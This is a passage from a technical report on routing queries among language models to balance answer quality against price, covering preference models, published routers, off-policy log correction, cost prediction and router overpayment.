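If models A, B and C have strengths of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 on a query, A beats B with probability sigmoid(0.5) = 0.62 and C with probability sigmoid(1.0) = 0.73. Training uses binary cross-entropy, as for sigmoid heads, but each vote changes two scores. If A wins against B, the prediction of 0.62 was 0.38 too low, so training raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to 0.38, leaving C's unchanged. The scores also allow comparisons between models that were never paired, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C.

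Going from pairs to the whole pool takes one more assumption. Between A and B, the odds are e^0.5 to 1, or 1.65 to 1. Suppose these odds stay the same whichever other models take part, an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Each model's chance of coming first must then be proportional to e^θ, and since the chances add up to 1,

P(m ranks first given x) = e^(θ_m(x)) / Σ e^(θ_j(x)).

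This is the softmax of the strengths. The Plackett-Luce model extends it to full rankings by applying the same rule to the remaining models after each place is filled. In the example, A has a 0.62 chance of beating B but a 0.51 chance of ranking first. If A's results against B and C were independent, its chance of beating both would be 0.62 × 0.73 = 0.45. Without the extra assumption, votes on pairs therefore don't determine the probability that a model is best.

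Models that succeed and fail together break that assumption. In the earlier example, A and B were right on the same 60% of queries and C was right on the other 40%. A and B therefore each beat C 60% of the time and always tie with each other. If a tie counts as half a win, strengths of 0.41, 0.41 and 0 fit these results exactly, and their softmax is 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. But the true probabilities of being the best model are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With ten copies of A instead of two, the softmax would give C only 6%, although C would still be the only model to answer correctly on 40% of the queries.

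The choice itself is sound here, since A and B have the highest strengths and also answer the most queries correctly. But votes, like winner labels, don't record how much better the preferred answer was.

### RouteLLM

In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) used votes from Chatbot Arena to train routers that choose between an expensive model and a cheap one. They kept 65,000 of 80,000 votes for training, covering 64 models, but this left an average of only about 32 votes for each of the 2,016 possible pairs. They therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score, called the top two strong and the third weak, and trained the routers to predict the probability that a strong model would beat a weak one. The query goes to the strong model if this probability reaches a threshold set by the operator.

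They compared four predictors:

- Similarity-weighted ranking fits new Bradley-Terry strengths for every query. A vote on a closely matching prompt counts ten times as much as a vote on an unrelated one.
- Matrix factorisation multiplies query and model vectors, as EmbedLLM does, and applies a sigmoid to the difference between two models' scores.
- A BERT classifier fine-tunes a small text encoder.
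- A Llama 3 classifier fine-tunes a language model with 8 billion parameters to output the probability of a win.

Ong and colleagues also tried supplementing the votes with two kinds of labels. The first came from about 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers, and the second from about 120,000 comparisons in which GPT-4 judged answers by GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B. The comparisons cost only about $700, partly because an existing dataset contained the GPT-4 answers.

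The table shows how much of the quality gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 each router recovered, averaged over different limits on the share of queries sent to GPT-4. Random routing scores about 0.50. MT Bench has open-ended questions, with a language model grading the answers, and GSM8K has school math problems.

| Router | MT Bench, votes only | MT Bench, with judge labels | MMLU, votes only | MMLU, with answer key | GSM8K, votes only | GSM8K, with judge labels |
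|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| BERT | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Training on votes alone was useful only on MT Bench, whose questions most resemble Arena prompts. On MMLU and GSM8K, these routers did about as well as chance or slightly worse. Adding the MMLU labels, which made up less than 2% of the training data, raised every router to at least 0.57, so a few relevant examples helped more than tens of thousands of votes on other kinds of prompts. The large gains on MT Bench are harder to interpret, because a language model supplied both the added training labels and the test grades.

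The matrix factorisation router closed half the gap between the weaker model and GPT-4 on MT Bench while sending 13.4% of queries to GPT-4. Random routing had to send 49%, or 3.66 times as many, to achieve the same result. Ong and colleagues report this ratio as the cost saving over GPT-4, but it compares the router with random routing, not with sending every query to GPT-4.

The same routers also worked on MT Bench without retraining when the researchers replaced both models. The routers scored between 0.66 and 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet, and between 0.67 and 0.77 with two sizes of Llama 3.1. This suggests they had learned in general which queries need a stronger model.

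### A leaderboard for each prompt

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, estimated the strengths of 130 models on each prompt. Ranking models separately for each topic would take too many votes. For instance, questions about the database language SQL make up 0.6% of Arena prompts, and a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so ranking models on SQL would take around a million votes in total. A network that takes the prompt as input can also learn from votes on related topics.

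The researchers started with language models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a linear layer that has one output per candidate model, then trained the network on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. The network produces the strengths of all 130 candidate models in one pass.

Plain Bradley-Terry strengths, like softmax scores, can't show whether either answer is any good. Arena users can vote that both answers are bad, however, and Frick and colleagues use these votes by adding an imaginary bad model with a strength of 0. The probability of a "both bad" vote is then

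1 / (1 + e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B)).

For strengths of 1.5 and 1.0, this probability is 12%. Subtracting 3 from both strengths raises it to 74%, although the plain model would still give A a 62% chance of beating B. These strengths therefore carry some information about absolute quality.

In January 2025 Frick and colleagues entered four of their routers in the Arena as if each were a single model, and collected 8,616 votes. Each router sent each prompt to whichever of 34 models it predicted would answer best, regardless of price. All four beat the best single model, Gemini-exp-1206, which scored 1364. The best router scored 1389, and on the Arena's scale a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of votes. This router used a 1.5-billion-parameter network and also beat the 7-billion version. Frick and colleagues attribute that result to statistical variation, so luck probably accounts for some of the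 router's lead over Gemini as well. When each system was judged by its worst category, the router led Gemini by 51 points.

The 7-billion-parameter version also beat every individual model in its pool on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objective answers. RouteLLM's vote-trained routers had failed on similar material. Frick and colleagues had over twenty times as many votes, which may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different tests and candidate models.

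Under the Bradley-Terry model, always choosing the strongest model gives the highest win rate against any mix of opponents. Frick and colleagues note that this fails if preferences are not transitive. If A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a single score per model cannot describe the results. Dishonest votes are another risk. *Leaderboard Hacking* reports that rankings remain open to manipulation as long as they rely on Bradley-Terry, and a router trained on the same votes could learn from the manipulated ones.

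### Correcting logs for past choices

A router's logs contain real queries, but each record shows the outcome for only one model. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) explain in *Causal LLM Routing* that past routing decisions also bias the records. Suppose 500 easy and 500 hard queries arrive. The old router sends 90% of the hard queries, chosen at random, to a strong model and the other 10% to a weak model. For the easy queries, it reverses these proportions.

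| Model and query type | Calls | Right answers | Share of this type sent to the model | Right answers ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, easy | 50 | 48 | 0.1 | 480 |
| Strong, hard | 450 | 315 | 0.9 | 350 |
| Weak, easy | 450 | 405 | 0.9 | 450 |
| Weak, hard | 50 | 15 | 0.1 | 150 |

In the raw logs, the weak model is right on 84% of its calls and the strong model on only 73%, because the strong model got most of the hard queries. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this imbalance by dividing each result by its propensity, the probability that the old router would send that query to that model. Only one in ten easy queries went to the strong model, so each of those counts as ten. The weighted totals are 480 + 350 = 830 right answers out of 1,000 for the strong model and 600 for the weak model, or accuracies of 83% and 60% on the full workload.

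In general, if π_m(x) is the propensity and y_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimated accuracy of model m over n logged queries is

(1/n) · Σ y_i / π_m(x_i), summed over the queries that went to m.

The old router sends query x to model m with probability π_m(x), and when it does, the query adds p_m(x)/π_m(x) to the sum on average. The query's expected contribution is the product of the two, p_m(x), so the estimate is correct on average. To evaluate a new router, the engineer sums over the queries for which the old router chose the model the new one would choose.

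The propensity cancels only if it is above zero, a condition that *Boosted Off-Policy Learning* (2022) calls full support. If the old router never tried a model, the sum is empty and the estimate is 0, however good the model is. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) studies the extreme case, a system that makes no random choices. Most of the routers described so far work this way. They always pick the model with the highest score, so every propensity is 0 or 1, and their logs contain no outcomes for the alternatives.

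Small propensities also make estimates imprecise. If a router sends 1% of queries at random to a model that is right 80% of the time, 10,000 logged queries give an estimate of that model's accuracy with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The standard error would be 0.4 points if the model had answered all 10,000. Spreading queries evenly over all models is not always the best remedy. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which this produces highly inaccurate estimates because the policy being evaluated uses only a few of the options.

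Tsiourvas and colleagues use a doubly robust estimate, which combines the weights with an ordinary predictor p̂_m(x). When model m answered the query, the estimate is

p̂_m(x) + (y − p̂_m(x)) / π_m(x),

and otherwise it is just p̂_m(x). With enough data, this converges on the right value if either the predictor or the propensities are accurate. Tsiourvas and colleagues apply it to quality minus λ times cost, then train a router to lose as little of that quantity as possible compared with the best choice. For a model that was never tried, however, the estimate remains the predictor's guess.

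Both corrections also assume that the old choice of model depended only on the recorded query and chance. This assumption often fails when users choose the model themselves. Someone may switch to a stronger model because an earlier answer was poor, or because the task is harder than its wording suggests. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) addresses this problem and notes that standard methods assume it doesn't occur.

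### Trying other models on purpose

To fill the gaps, a router has to send some queries to models it doesn't currently rate highest. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses an option and sees only that option's result. One approach is to make the choice random. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) trains a router that outputs a softmax over the models. If the router draws its choice from that distribution, every model has some chance of being chosen, and the log can record the exact probability of each choice (its propensity).

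MixLLM instead adds a bonus for uncertainty. It predicts each model's quality and cost, then adds

α · φ(x)ᵀ A_m⁻¹ φ(x),

where the matrix A_m accumulates the embeddings of the queries that model m has already answered. The bonus is large when the new query is unlike any of them and shrinks as similar queries accumulate. Wang, Liu and colleagues set α to 0.01. If A_m starts as the identity matrix and embeddings have length 1, the bonus is at most 0.01, so it only affects choices between models with nearly equal scores.

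MixLLM's best-known result, 97.25% of GPT-4's quality at 24.18% of its cost, comes from training on complete records before deployment. In a separate test of learning from feedback, Wang, Liu and colleagues trained the router on complete records for part of the RouterBench training queries, then trained it on the rest using only the chosen model's result.

| Queries with complete records | Before feedback | After good-or-bad feedback | After graded feedback |
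|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75.54% | 75.93% | 76.45% |
| 50% | 71.98% | 72.37% | 72.99% |
| 30% | 69.74% | 70.65% | 71.29% |

Graded feedback on 70% of the queries raised quality from 69.74% to 71.29%. Complete records for another 20% raised it further, to 71.98%. But with 11 models, those records require about 64,000 answers. The feedback used about 20,000, which a deployed system would generate anyway. The comparison is rough because the researchers kept spending similar within each row but not between rows. Feedback helped most on subjects absent from the initial training, where it raised quality from 71.43% to 73.89%.

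A system can also ask users to compare answers, which many people find easier than grading them. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a router that has two models answer each query and learns from the user's preference. It uses Thompson sampling, which maintains a probability distribution over possible scoring weights. For each query, the router draws two sets of weights and uses each set to pick the model with the highest score. Early on, the draws differ widely, so the router tries many models. As votes accumulate, both draws increasingly lead to the same model. An extra term encourages the router to keep exploring by favouring weights under which some model would beat the other draw's past choices.

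Chiang and colleagues measure regret, the difference between the best model's value and the average value of the two models the router picks. If the best model is worth 0.9 and the router picks models worth 0.9 and 0.7, the regret for that query is 0.1. In theory, total regret over T queries grows roughly as √T, so quadrupling the number of queries halves the average regret. This assumes that the features capture what matters about each query and model. In one simulation with ready-made OpenAI embeddings, total regret rose at an almost constant rate, which means the router learned very little.

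Regret fell after the researchers fine-tuned a small encoder to separate kinds of query and described each model by the kinds it handles well. They emphasise that this took only 35 queries on RouterBench, whereas MixLLM used at least 30% of the dataset. But they also gave the router every model's average score and cost on each of the seven benchmarks, taken from complete records. They simulated the votes from the same averages, so the router mainly had to identify which benchmark a query came from. In live use, each comparison would also require two answers instead of one.

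Designers often combine the approaches. *OrcaRouter* (2026) learns first from complete records and can then keep learning from feedback on its own choices. Moslem and Kelleher describe PILOT, a router that starts from human preference data and then updates itself from signals of success or failure.

### Records spread across organisations

Several companies may each hold part of the table but be unable to share their users' queries. *Federate the Router* (Askin, Patel and colleagues, January 2026) applies federated learning to this problem, so that participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In one version, a server sends the current router to the participants, each trains it briefly on its own records, and the server averages the resulting weights. Participants with more data have more influence on the average.

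Another version uses clusters, much as UniRoute does. Each participant clusters its own queries and sends only the cluster centres and sizes to the server, which merges them into a common set. The participants then report each model's average accuracy and cost in every common cluster, along with the number of queries. If one company saw a model succeed on 8 of 10 queries in a cluster and another saw it succeed on 15 of 30, the combined estimate is 23 out of 40, or 57.5%. The participants never share the queries themselves, but the centres and averages still reveal something about them.

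Askin and colleagues simulated ten participants by dividing RouterBench unevenly among them. Each training query had a result from only one model, and some participants had very few results for some models. The table gives accuracy averaged over the range of costs, on test queries from the whole benchmark.

| Router | Trained by each participant alone | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.683 | 0.750 |
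| Clusters | 0.655 | 0.747 |

Joint training did about as well as training on the pooled data. It also helped participants on their own kinds of queries, because others had tried models they had not. To add three new models, each participant had to test them on only 10% of its prompts.

When participants' queries differed greatly from one another, the shared neural network sometimes did worse than a participant's own router. Askin and colleagues therefore mixed the two sets of estimates, giving more weight to whichever had the smaller error on that participant's records. Selection bias is a separate problem. Their proof for the clustered router assumes that participants tried the models uniformly. A company that sends only its hardest queries to its strongest model would report a misleadingly low average for that model, as in the log example.

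### Estimating quality without labels

*SMOOTHIE* (Guha, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates each model's error without labels, by measuring how far the models' answers agree. It embeds each answer and assumes that the embedding differs from that of the unknown correct answer by an error that is independent of the other models' errors. The average squared distance between two models' answers is then the sum of their average squared errors. With three models, this gives three equations in three unknowns. If the average squared distances are 3 between A and B, 5 between A and C, and 6 between B and C, then A's average squared error is (3 + 5 − 6)/2 = 1, B's is 2 and C's is 4, so A is the best model. To make the estimate specific to a query, the method averages the distances over similar queries.

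On 14 combinations of task and model pool, Smoothie identified the best model 9 times. Random guessing among these pools of four or five models would be right about three times. The method removes the need to grade answers, but every model still has to answer the queries used for the estimates. It also fails when models make the same mistakes. If models A and B always give identical answers and C disagrees, the equations assign no error to A or B and all of it to C, even if C is right.

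## Choosing a model when calls have different prices

Whatever records a router learns from, it estimates each model's quality on a query and then weighs that estimate against price. Choosing the model with the highest p_m(x) − λ·c_m, the formula from the opening section, is the best rule for an operator who wants the most right answers for a given average spend.

### Deriving the rule

Let c_m(x) be the expected cost of having model m answer query x. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, the expected loss is 1 − p_m(x). The operator wants a router that minimizes average loss, and so maximizes the share of right answers, while spending at most B per query on average.

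The budget links all the queries, because money spent on one is not available for another. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, removes this link by charging for spending instead of limiting it. Write Q(r) for the share of queries that router r gets right on average and C(r) for its average cost. With λ fixed at zero or above, the task is to maximise

Q(r) − λ·C(r).

This is an average over queries with no constraint between them, so the router can maximise it one query at a time:

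r(x) = the m that maximises p_m(x) − λ·c_m(x).

Now suppose that for some λ this router spends exactly B. No other router r′ can score higher on the combined measure, so

Q(r′) ≤ Q(r) − λ·(B − C(r′)).

If r′ also stays within the budget, B − C(r′) is at least zero, so r′ cannot get more right answers than r. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove a version of this result for pools whose models change, and UniRoute is based on that version.

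The table applies the rule to one query and three models, with λ in units of probability per dollar.

| Model | p_m(x) | Cost per call | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | $0.010 | 0.860 | 0.810 | 0.760 |
| B | 0.80 | $0.001 | 0.800 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| C | 0.55 | $0.002 | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.530 |

A and B tie when 0.86 − 0.010λ = 0.80 − 0.001λ, so λ = 0.06/0.009, or about 6.7 per dollar. The router sends the query to A when λ is below that value and to B when it is above. A costs 0.9 cents more than B and adds 0.06 right answers on average, or 15 cents per extra right answer, so A is the better choice only if the operator values a right answer at more than 15 cents. The router never picks C, because C is less accurate than B and costs twice as much.

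A model can also lose at every λ even if no single rival is both more accurate and cheaper. Suppose a model D had a probability of 0.81 at $0.005. D would be more accurate than B and cheaper than A, but no value of λ would select it, because sending 44% of such queries to A and the rest to B would cost the same on average and get 82.7% right.

Sometimes no value of λ makes the router spend exactly B, because many queries switch models at the same λ. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, prove that the best router then chooses at random between the tied models. In their example, one model costs 0.9 per call and the other costs 1. Their estimated qualities are, respectively, 0.8 and 0.5 on mathematics, 0.5 and 0.8 on code, and 0.8 and 0.9 on generic queries. At λ = 1, the models tie on generic queries. If each type makes up a third of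 the workload, the average cost drops from 0.967 to 0.933 as λ rises past 1. To spend an average of 0.943 per query, the router sends 70% of the generic queries to the cheaper model and 30% to the other.

An operator can find λ by running the rule on past queries and adjusting λ. Raising λ never raises the estimated average cost, so a simple search finds the right value.

A cap on the price of each call is a different constraint from an average budget. With a cap of half a cent, the router could never choose A, even for a query that A has a 90% chance of answering correctly and B has a 10% chance. With an average budget of half a cent per call, it could use the savings from easy queries to pay for A on that one. Once the cap exceeds the price of the most expensive model, price no longer affects the choice.

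### One set of estimates for every trade-off

In this plug-in approach, the router estimates p_m(x) and c_m(x) before applying λ, so an operator can use the same estimates to serve free users at λ = 10 and paying customers at λ = 2. *CARROT* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to any number of measures, such as error, cost and delay. For any weighting of these measures, the ideal choice depends only on each model's expected value on each one.

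Somerstep and colleagues also trained some routers for a single λ each, as Li did. CARROT performed as well as these routers despite being more flexible.

One version of CARROT averages results over the nearest past queries, and the other fine-tunes RoBERTa, a small text encoder. On RouterBench, CARROT reached about the same accuracy as GPT-4 at half the cost, and 95% of GPT-4's accuracy at a fifth of the cost. Somerstep and colleagues also built SPROUT, a collection of about 44,000 queries answered by 13 newer models. On SPROUT, CARROT matched or beat GPT-4o on every component benchmark at 30% of its cost. But the pool included Llama 3.3 70B, which cost $0.90 per million output tokens compared with GPT-4o's $10, so some of that saving might have been possible without a router.

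### Predicting what a call will cost

Providers charge by the token, so the cost of a call is

c_m(x) = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens.

The router can count the input tokens in advance, but not the output tokens. In 2024, before reasoning models became common, Dekoninck and colleagues considered cost easier to approximate than quality, and less critical. Reasoning models generate long hidden reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for every token of it. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that this hidden reasoning accounts for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens.

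List prices can therefore be misleading. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine tasks and compared every pair. The model with the lower list price cost more in total in 21.8% of the comparisons, and in 32% in a later version of the paper with twelve tasks. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved the same competition problem. GPT-5.2 generated 1,023 tokens at $14 per million, which cost 1.4 cents, while Gemini generated 12,335 tokens at $3 per million, which cost 3.7 cents. When the researchers left out the cost of hidden reasoning, 70% of the reversals disappeared.

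An average cost per model, measured on real queries, corrects for such reversals, but it is the same for short and long answers. Suppose that A and B in the table above both write answers a fifth of their usual length for some query, so that A costs $0.002 and B costs $0.0002. At λ = 10, A scores 0.84 and B scores 0.798, so the query should go to A, but a router that uses average costs would send it to B. If both models' answer lengths change by the same factor, A is the better choice at λ = 10 whenever the answers are shorter than two thirds of their usual length.

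Published routers estimate the unknown output length in different ways. *LLM Router* prices each model at its median output length in the training data. *Breaking Model Lock-in* (2026) describes ZeroRouter, which groups queries by estimated difficulty and looks up each model's average output length for that group.

Milios and Pal (2026), in *Scout Before You Route*, measured the savings from better cost estimates. Their five candidates were combinations of a reasoning model and an effort setting. For each candidate, one linear predictor estimated the chance of a right answer and another estimated the output length, both from the prefill activations of a small frozen language model, Qwen3-4B. In the main comparisons, the routers used the same success estimates and differed only in how they estimated cost. The table shows the savings at equal accuracy, compared with pricing each model at its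 median output length.

| Dataset | Saving with costs known in advance | Saving with predicted costs |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (knowledge) | 60.6% | 33.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.0% | 23.4% |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 51.9% | 31.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 40.1% | 27.8% |
| CodeContests (code) | 35.8% | 9.4% |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 10.0% | 0.4% |

On three other datasets, using predicted costs saved 15% to 24%. BigCodeBench solutions are short and similar in length, so predicting costs could save little. On CodeContests, solution lengths varied a lot, but no method predicted them well.

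On most mathematics and code datasets, harder problems also led to longer answers, so a router that estimated length from the predicted chance of success did about as well as one with a separate length predictor. On MMLU-Pro, the router with the separate predictor was 18.4% cheaper because length and difficulty were less closely related. It kept most of this advantage with only 20 labelled problems.

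The savings depend on which models are in the pool. When Milios and Pal removed the cheapest candidate, the saving on LiveCodeBench fell from 27.8% to 6.5%. With five models that don't reason before answering, predicting costs saved less than half as much on LiveCodeBench and about a thirtieth as much on MMLU-Pro. This fits with an earlier finding by Somerstep and colleagues. For CARROT, whose pools contained almost no reasoning models, predicting each query's cost added little to using an average.

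Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict the cost of a single query well, because some runs of the same query used up to 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens as others. This variation matters less for routing, because the optimal rule needs only the expected cost and differences between runs average out over thousands of calls. The variation between runs may also be small in typical cases. On CodeContests, differences between problems accounted for 92% to 96% of the variation in each model's output length.

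### How quickly a router can learn

Estimates improve with more records, and CARROT's theory describes how quickly the router's choices improve as records are added. Somerstep and colleagues measure this by excess risk, which in this report's notation is a router's average shortfall in p_m(x) − λ·c_m(x) compared with an ideal router that knows the true probabilities and expected costs. Their result depends on four quantities.

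- n is the number of training queries, each with results from every model.
- d is the dimension of the space of queries, such as the number of entries in the embedding.
- γ (gamma) measures smoothness. If γ = 1, two queries a distance δ apart differ in any model's probability by at most a constant times δ. A lower γ allows sharper changes.
- α (alpha) describes the margin, the gap in p_m(x) − λ·c_m(x) between the best model and the runner-up. The share of queries with a gap between 0 and t is at most a constant times t^α, so a higher α means fewer close calls.

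The core of the argument is short. Suppose the router averages past results within a distance h of the new query. Smoothness limits the error from using different queries to about h^γ. The neighbourhood contains about n·h^d records, so the sampling error is about 1/√(n·h^d). The two errors balance at h = n^(−1/(2γ+d)), which gives a total error of about

ε = n^(−γ/(2γ+d)).

An error of ε in each estimate can change the choice only if the gap between the models is below 2ε, and the router then loses at most 2ε. The margin condition limits such queries to a share of about ε^α. Multiplying the share by the loss gives an excess risk of about

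ε^(1+α) = n^(−γ(1+α)/(2γ+d)).

Exact ties do no harm, since either choice is equally good.

Somerstep and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any training method and any n, the method's excess risk is at least a constant times this amount on some workload that meets the assumptions. No method can therefore guarantee a faster rate over all such workloads. The plug-in approach achieves this rate with suitable estimates, which makes it "minimax rate-optimal".

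The guarantee of rate-optimality applies to the worst-case workload, so another method may learn faster on a particular one. It doesn't specify the constants, so two rate-optimal routers can have very different excess risk at any realistic n. Excess risk is measured against an ideal router that uses only the embedding, so it excludes errors caused by information the encoder has lost. The proof also relies on local polynomial regression, which fits a polynomial to the training examples near each query, whereas the experiments used nearest neighbours and RoBERTa.

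The dimension has by far the largest effect. The table takes γ = 1 and α = 1, for which the rate is n^(−2/(2+d)).

| Dimension d | Exponent | Records needed to halve the excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.50 | 4 times as many |
| 10 | −0.17 | 64 times as many |
| 28 | −0.067 | about 33,000 times as many |
| 384 | −0.0052 | about 10⁵⁸ times as many |

When d is 384, the size of MiniLM's vectors, ten times as many records would lower the guaranteed excess risk by only 1.2%. Li estimates that the intrinsic dimension of RouterBench's embeddings is between 2 and 28, and the guarantee would improve faster with more records if it depended on that dimension instead of d. But CARROT's theorem doesn't cover embeddings that vary in only a few directions, because it assumes that queries fill a region in all d directions.

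In practice, routers can learn from 384-entry embeddings because their predictors assume more than smoothness. A linear head, for example, has only 384 weights and a constant to estimate for each model. But if a model's success does not follow such a simple pattern, more data will not correct the error. Rate optimality is therefore a weak reason to prefer one practical router over another. A better reason to use the plug-in approach is that it works for every λ.

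### When routers overpay

*When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026), first posted as *When Routing Collapses*, studies how often routers choose an expensive model when a cheaper one would have done as well. The November 2026 version substantially develops the explanation. Each router in the study discards the models whose predicted cost for the query exceeds a cap, then picks the highest-scoring one that remains.

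On RouterBench, several routers sent nearly every query to GPT-4 once the spending cap allowed it. An oracle with access to every model's results, which chose the cheapest of the best models for each query, picked GPT-4 less than 20% of the time. Lai and colleagues say that a router overpays when it picks one of the best affordable models for a query but a cheaper model does equally well.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Queries with an opportunity |
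|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | text | 94.7% |
| MMR-Bench | text and images | 93.2% |
| RouterEval | text, large pool of models | 97.0% |
| MixInstruct | text, graded on a continuous scale | 14.2% |

Scores on MixInstruct rarely match exactly, so the tie rate depends on how large a difference still counts as a tie. The rate is 0.5% if only exact matches count and 44.4% if differences of up to 0.02 count.

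Opportunities alone do not explain why routers lean towards expensive models. Lai and colleagues split each model's score into two parts:

S_m(x) = the model's average score over all queries + a query-specific part.

If two models have the same average and the query-specific parts are equally likely to favour either, the expensive model scores higher on half the queries. If it has the higher average, it scores higher on more than half. In a simulation with random noise alone, the expensive model scored higher in 50% to 51% of equal-quality cases. Adding a small bonus for models that had done well in training raised this to between 68% and 79%, and shuffling the bonuses among the models returned it to about 50%.

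The researchers then measured the same preference for the expensive model in trained routers, using the full score and each of its parts. A figure of 50% means no preference.

| Type of router | Full score | Average only | Query-specific part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 78.8% | 94.8% | 47.7% |
| Pairwise ranking | 81.6% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| Classification | 53.0% | 56.6% | 48.4% |

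In the first three types, the averages account for the whole preference, which arises differently in each. Regression pulls uncertain predictions towards each model's overall average. Nearest-neighbour routers do something similar when they average over large neighbourhoods, and their preference grew with the number of neighbours. Pairwise ranking learns which models win most often, and ties don't train it to favour the cheaper one.

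Classification routers are the exception, because the average they learn for each model reflects how often that model was labeled the winner, which depends on the tie rule as well as on ability. This average need not rise with price, so a router can consistently favor some models without overpaying. But a router that doesn't favor expensive models can still perform poorly. A classifier trained on cost-aware labels never scored above 57.2% on RouterBench, while most of the other routers reached about 80%.

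Lai and colleagues also ruled out some other causes. The pattern persisted when they tested routers on the queries used to train them, and when they gave every model's scores the same spread. Using true costs instead of predicted ones made little difference on three of the four benchmarks.

The definition of "overpayment", however, relies on results that no router can see in advance. Models A and B from the start of this section have probabilities of 0.86 and 0.80. If their results are independent, both models are right on 68.8% of queries and both are wrong on 2.8%, so a router that always chose A would overpay on 71.6% of queries by this definition. But A's higher average score accurately reflects its ability, and A is the correct choice for an operator who wants the most right answers, has only those probabilities to go on, and has a cap that allows both models.

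The cap sends these queries to A because it does not account for price among the models it allows. With the same estimates, the optimal rule would send them to B for any λ above 6.7 per dollar. Lai and colleagues did not test existing routers with that rule. Their closest test used a regression trained to predict quality minus a fixed penalty for cost, which builds one trade-off into the router. They also tested Jev 1.14, a version of the decision model used in SeLMRoute. It overpaid on 79% of RouterBench queries, but it was instructed to ignore cost, and its instructions contained no prices.

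### EquiRouter

Lai and colleagues' remedy, EquiRouter, teaches the router to prefer cheaper models when quality is equal. It combines a frozen query embedding with a learned vector for each model and turns each combination into a score. Training compares the models in pairs. If one did better on a query by more than a tolerance δ, it should score higher. Otherwise the cheaper one should. For a pair in which model i should score above model j, the loss is

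log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))).

Suppose A and B both answer correctly and B is cheaper. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.0, the loss is 0.97. If training reverses the two scores, the loss falls to 0.47. A second loss, the squared error, keeps the scores close to the models' actual quality.

The pairs record which model is cheaper but not by how much, as do labels that go to the cheapest winner. How strongly price affects the ranking depends on weights that the researchers set separately for each benchmark. The ranking loss has a tenth of the squared error's weight on RouterBench and 50 times its weight on MixInstruct.

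The main results table shows the lowest average cost at which a router matches the best single model, as a share of that model's cost. It also includes a version of EquiRouter trained without the cheaper-model pairs.

| Benchmark | EquiRouter | Without cheaper-model pairs | Best competing router |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 0.891 | 0.893 | 0.975 |
| MMR-Bench | 0.878 | 0.888 | 0.990 |
| MixInstruct | 0.952 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
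| RouterEval | 0.778 | 0.788 | 0.872 |

EquiRouter matched the best single model at 5% to 22% lower cost, and no competitor did so for less. But its preference for cheaper models, which follows from the diagnosis of overpayment, contributed only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. Most of the advantage came from learning to rank the models and from the way EquiRouter combines query and model vectors.

The measure is also sensitive to tiny differences in accuracy. On RouterBench, a simple neural network peaked at 0.8054, just missed the target and received no score, while EquiRouter peaked at 0.8055. These results come from training on 40% of the queries. When routers were trained on 60%, two competitors matched GPT-4 more cheaply than EquiRouter on RouterBench, at 0.887 and 0.907 compared with 0.919. On RouterEval, a clustering router was cheaper than EquiRouter with both 60% and 80%. Costs on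 MixInstruct and RouterEval are estimated from model size, not actual prices.

EquiRouter's advantage nearly vanished in an independent test where price entered the choice of model through a weighted formula much like the optimal rule. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 16 routers, including an earlier version of EquiRouter, on quality minus weighted cost. With equal weights, EquiRouter scored 31.13, compared with 31.25 for Zooter, the 2023 router trained on reward scores, and 30.94 for nearest neighbours. Across four weightings, the top five routers were on average 0.18 points apart.

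## Whether the estimated probabilities can be trusted

A router that subtracts λ·c_m from p_m(x) uses its estimates as if they were true probabilities, but a predictor can rank the models well and still give probabilities that are too high, too low or too close together.

### Measuring calibration

*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) defines a predictor as calibrated if a fraction p of the cases with a forecast of p turn out positive. For a router, this means that a model should correctly answer 70% of the queries for which the router estimates its probability of success at 0.70. Suppose a predictor gives model A one of three estimates on each of 1,000 test queries.

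| Estimate | Queries | Share A answers correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 400 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

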